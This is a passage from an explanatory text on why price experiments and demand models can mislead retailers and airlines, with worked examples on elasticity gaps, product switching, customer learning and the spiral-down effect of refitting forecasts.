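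Some specialists doubt the experimental figure instead. Lars Roemheld, one of the paper's two reviewers in The Unjournal's *Observational Price Variation in Scanner Data Does Not Reproduce Experimental Price Elasticities*, considers what an elasticity of −0.34 implies. If the chain raised its prices by 20 per cent, it would sell about 7 per cent fewer items and take about 12 per cent more money. Net profit in American grocery retailing is 2 to 3 per cent of sales, and the price rise would lift it to 13 to 15 per cent. It is hard to believe that grocers have overlooked such a large gain.

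Roemheld suggests several explanations. Staff may not have put every experimental price on the shelf, shops may have run out of products whose price had fallen, and shoppers may not have noticed the changes. In the ordinary records, 93 per cent of price changes were temporary reductions, which shops usually advertise. If shoppers missed the unadvertised changes, both elasticities could be right. A system that plans promotions would then need the elasticity for advertised sales, and one that sets everyday prices would need the elasticity for unadvertised changes. However, Bray and colleagues still found the gap when they left out the temporary reductions.

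His last explanation matters for any trial that changes many prices at random. The rises and cuts roughly cancelled out, so a shopper's whole basket cost about the same as before and shoppers had no reason to switch supermarkets. If the chain raised every price by 20 per cent, some shoppers would leave. The −0.34 describes what happens when one product becomes more expensive while the rest of the shop costs the same.

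The other reviewer, who is anonymous, questions the word "bias". The experiment moved prices to levels where elasticity may differ, so a model that assumes constant elasticity could produce a gap even without confounding. The reviewer accepts that the gap is large and may have other causes too. In a later version of the paper, Bray, Stamatopoulos and Sanders (2024) report that splitting the estimates by price level and by the size of the price change doesn't remove the gap.

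### Customers who differ from the training data

Even experimental data go out of date. Simester, Timoshenko and Zoumpoulis (2019), in *Targeting Prospective Customers*, used a large field experiment to train seven methods for choosing which promotion to send each potential customer. They then tested the seven resulting policies in a second large field experiment, alongside policies that treated everyone alike. When the training data were ideal, methods that model how customers respond did better than methods that copy what worked for similar people. This advantage disappeared when the data had flaws that firms commonly face.

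The study examined four problems with the data. In covariate shift, the mix of customers changes between the training data and the campaign. In concept shift, the same kind of customer starts to respond differently. The training data may also contain only averages for groups of customers, or far more examples of some cases than of others. The methods that performed best with good data deteriorated most when the data got worse.

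Suppose a coupon gains a shop £2 from each new customer and loses it £1 on each regular, who would have bought anyway. During an experiment, 60 per cent of residents in one postcode are new customers, so the coupon gains an average of £0.80 per resident. If the shop stores only that average, it will send coupons to the postcode again next season. By then only 20 per cent of residents are new customers, and each coupon loses an average of £0.40. Held-out records from the experiment would not have revealed the problem, because they contain the same 60 per cent share of new customers.

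A campaign can also change how customers respond to it. Ebbes, Ascarza and Netzer (2026) analysed large marketing field experiments with nearly half a million customers and found that people responded less with each repeated contact and recovered only slowly. A trial that contacts each customer once therefore measures the response at its strongest. About two-thirds of the variation in response came from customer differences that the firm had not recorded, which limits the gains from any policy based on recorded data. A targeting policy they evaluated on held-out data still raised revenue on average while contacting far fewer people, with gains above 10 per cent in some settings.

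### Products that share customers

A randomised trial gives a fair comparison if the treatment of one product does not affect the others, but in a shop it often does. Suppose two similar coats each sell 50 a week at £50, bringing in £2,500 each. The shop tests a price of £40 on one of them and sells 75 that week. Of the 25 extra sales, 10 are to new customers and 15 are to people who would have bought the other coat.

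| | Coat at the new price | Coat at the old price |
|---|---|---|
| Before the trial | £2,500 | £2,500 |
| During the trial | £3,000 | £1,750 |
| Both coats at £40 | £2,400 | £2,400 |

In the trial, the cheaper coat earns 71 per cent more than the other. When the shop cuts both prices, nobody has a reason to switch, each coat gains only its 10 new customers, and revenue falls by 4 per cent. The shop could have spotted the problem by adding up the takings from both coats, which had already fallen from £5,000 to £4,750 during the trial.

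For price rises, the error usually goes the other way. Customers switch from the more expensive product to an untreated one that is still cheap, so the trial understates what the shop would earn by raising both prices. Rue La La reduced this effect by putting all competing products in an event in the same trial group, although customers could still switch to another event. Loh and colleagues ignored switching in both the forecast and the optimiser, and products from the two randomly chosen groups appeared in the same promotions. If the deeper discounts in one group drew customers from the other, part of the 3 per cent average gain from the demand model was a transfer between the groups. The Alibaba trials had the same weakness.

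### Rivals who reply and customers who learn

Competitors take time to react, and may not notice a trial that covers only a few products. Suppose a shop cuts a price from £10 to £9 and sells 120 items a week instead of 100 while its rival stays at £10. Revenue rises by 8 per cent, and a three-week trial would record only this gain. If the rival matches the cut a month later and the shop's sales fall back to 105, revenue is 5.5 per cent below its original level.

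Rue La La and ZipRecruiter had reasons to worry less about this. Rue La La accepted the tool's price rises only when other websites were charging more, and only about 15 per cent of its customers said in a survey that they sometimes compared prices elsewhere. For ZipRecruiter, Dubé and Misra reasoned that a price rise was unlikely to start a price war. The company raised its price to $249 soon after the first experiment and kept it there for at least five years, which is some evidence that the gain lasted.

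Customers also learn to wait for sales, and a trial of a single sale measures the result before they have done so. Suppose a shop sells 60 coats a week at £50, and another 40 shoppers a week would pay only £40. Cutting the price to £40 in one week out of four sells 100 coats that week and raises revenue over the four weeks from £12,000 to £13,000. Once the sale becomes a habit, some of the 180 people who would have paid £50 in the other three weeks will wait for it. Each of them costs the shop £10, so the gain disappears if 100 of them wait.

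Rue La La's managers had a related concern about high prices. Their business depends on customers believing that each item is scarce. A price that leaves stock unsold leads to more events for the same product, which could weaken that belief. Five months of sales data could not show whether this would happen. With personalised prices, customers might learn which answers lead to a lower quote. Dubé and Misra think this unlikely at ZipRecruiter, because a firm that misdescribes its job gets worse candidates, but they can't rule it out in the long run.

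Researchers can measure some slow effects if they keep tracking customers after the trial. Of the firms that signed up to ZipRecruiter at $99 in September 2015, 38 per cent were still paying after four months, compared with 27 per cent of those that signed up at $249. Over those four months, the ranking of the prices by total revenue hardly changed. ZipRecruiter could therefore be fairly confident that its higher price was not simply gaining revenue in the first month and losing it later.

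### Refitting on data that the system produced

A trial usually tests a fixed version of a system, but firms refit their systems as new sales come in. Because those sales depend on the system's own decisions, refitting can make a good policy steadily worse. Airlines know this as the spiral-down effect, which Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt analysed mathematically in 2006.

Suppose an airline sells full-fare tickets at £200 and discount tickets at £100 on a plane with 100 seats. For every flight, 100 travellers look for a ticket, in random order. Eighty of them would pay £200 if they had to, but everyone takes a discount ticket while any remain. The airline assumes that full-fare demand equals full-fare sales on the last flight, so it holds that many seats at full fare for the next flight and offers the rest at a discount.

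| Flight | Seats held for full fare | Discount tickets sold | Full-fare tickets sold | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 80 | £16,000 |
| 2 | 80 | 20 | 64 | £14,800 |
| 3 | 64 | 36 | 51 | £13,800 |
| 4 | 51 | 49 | 41 | £13,100 |
| 5 | 41 | 59 | 33 | £12,500 |

On the second flight, the first 20 travellers buy discount tickets, and 16 of them would have paid full fare. Only 64 full-fare travellers are left, so the airline concludes that it held too many seats and holds fewer next time. The process continues until every seat sells at £100, for £10,000 a flight.

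A backtest that measures error in seats would show the forecast improving while revenue falls, because the forecast is 16 seats too high on the second flight and only 8 too high on the fifth. A live trial could also mislead. If an airline that holds 51 seats tries holding 80 on a random half of its flights, revenue on those flights will be 13 per cent higher. But if it then adopts the new level and refits the forecast after every flight, it will be back at 51 seats after two refits.

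In 2020, Perdomo and colleagues coined the term performative prediction for cases where a prediction changes the outcome it predicts. Decisions based on one version of a model produce the data used to fit the next. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated refitting converges if the data change little between versions, relative to how sharply the model's error rises as it moves away from its best fit. The model then reaches a stable point, where it is the best fit to the data that its own decisions produce. A stable point may still be a poor policy. In the airline example, holding no seats for full-fare passengers is stable, because the airline forecasts no full-fare sales, offers no full-fare seats and records no full-fare sales. The forecast is perfectly accurate, but revenue is at its lowest. The new tiers for heart transplants had a similar effect on their own data, because hospitals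 changed the treatments that determined a patient's tier.

Refitting can also correct a mistake. When the system in the busy-day shop starts charging £14 every day, it sells an average of 30 items instead of the 42 it forecast. The old records averaged 60 sales at £8. A line through these two averages has the true slope, a loss of five sales for each extra pound, and gives the best price of £10. This works because the system, unlike the manager, did not raise the price when the shop was busy. If the manager can still override it on busy days, the old error will gradually return.

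The airline's system is never corrected in this way, because each round of data repeats the last round's mistake. One remedy is to keep a random hold-out, as ASOS does. If the airline offered no discount tickets on a few randomly chosen flights, those flights would still sell about 80 full-fare tickets, however low the forecast for the other flights had fallen.
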